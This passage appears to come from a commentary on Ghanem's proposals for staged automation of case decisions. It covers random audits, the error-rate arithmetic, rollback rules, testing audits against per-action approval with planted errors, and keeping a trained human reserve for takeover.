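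The company then lets the software decide 50 cases a day. The company should pick these at random from all the cases it hopes to automate, because easy cases would make the software look better than it is. If it audits every decision, it would need six days to collect 300 audits with no errors and claim an error rate below 1%, or 60 error-free days to claim one below 0.1%. It must also wait for late outcomes, such as customers' fraud reports.

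Each expansion should require new evidence, and the company should record who approved it. If the company changes the model or its audits become too old, the software should go back to deciding a smaller share of cases. Good results at a small scale may not hold as that share grows, because thieves have little reason to study a system that decides one case in twenty. The company should keep its caps and watch for new attack patterns after each increase.

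Ghanem predicts that when there are many cases, auditing a sample of tightly limited automated actions will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. This is plausible because approval can quickly become routine, but Ghanem doesn't test it. A company could test it during the expansion by planting the same errors in cases subject to audit and cases that need approval, then comparing how many errors people catch in each group.

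By the last stage, the company needs only 19 hours of review a day, but stopping the automation would bring that back to 100. The extra 81 hours would require about ten more people. The company could train employees from other departments as a reserve and have each of them judge 40 ordinary cases a month without the software's help. This would take ten people 40 hours a month in total, and the company could use their results on planted cases to check whether they are still ready to take over.
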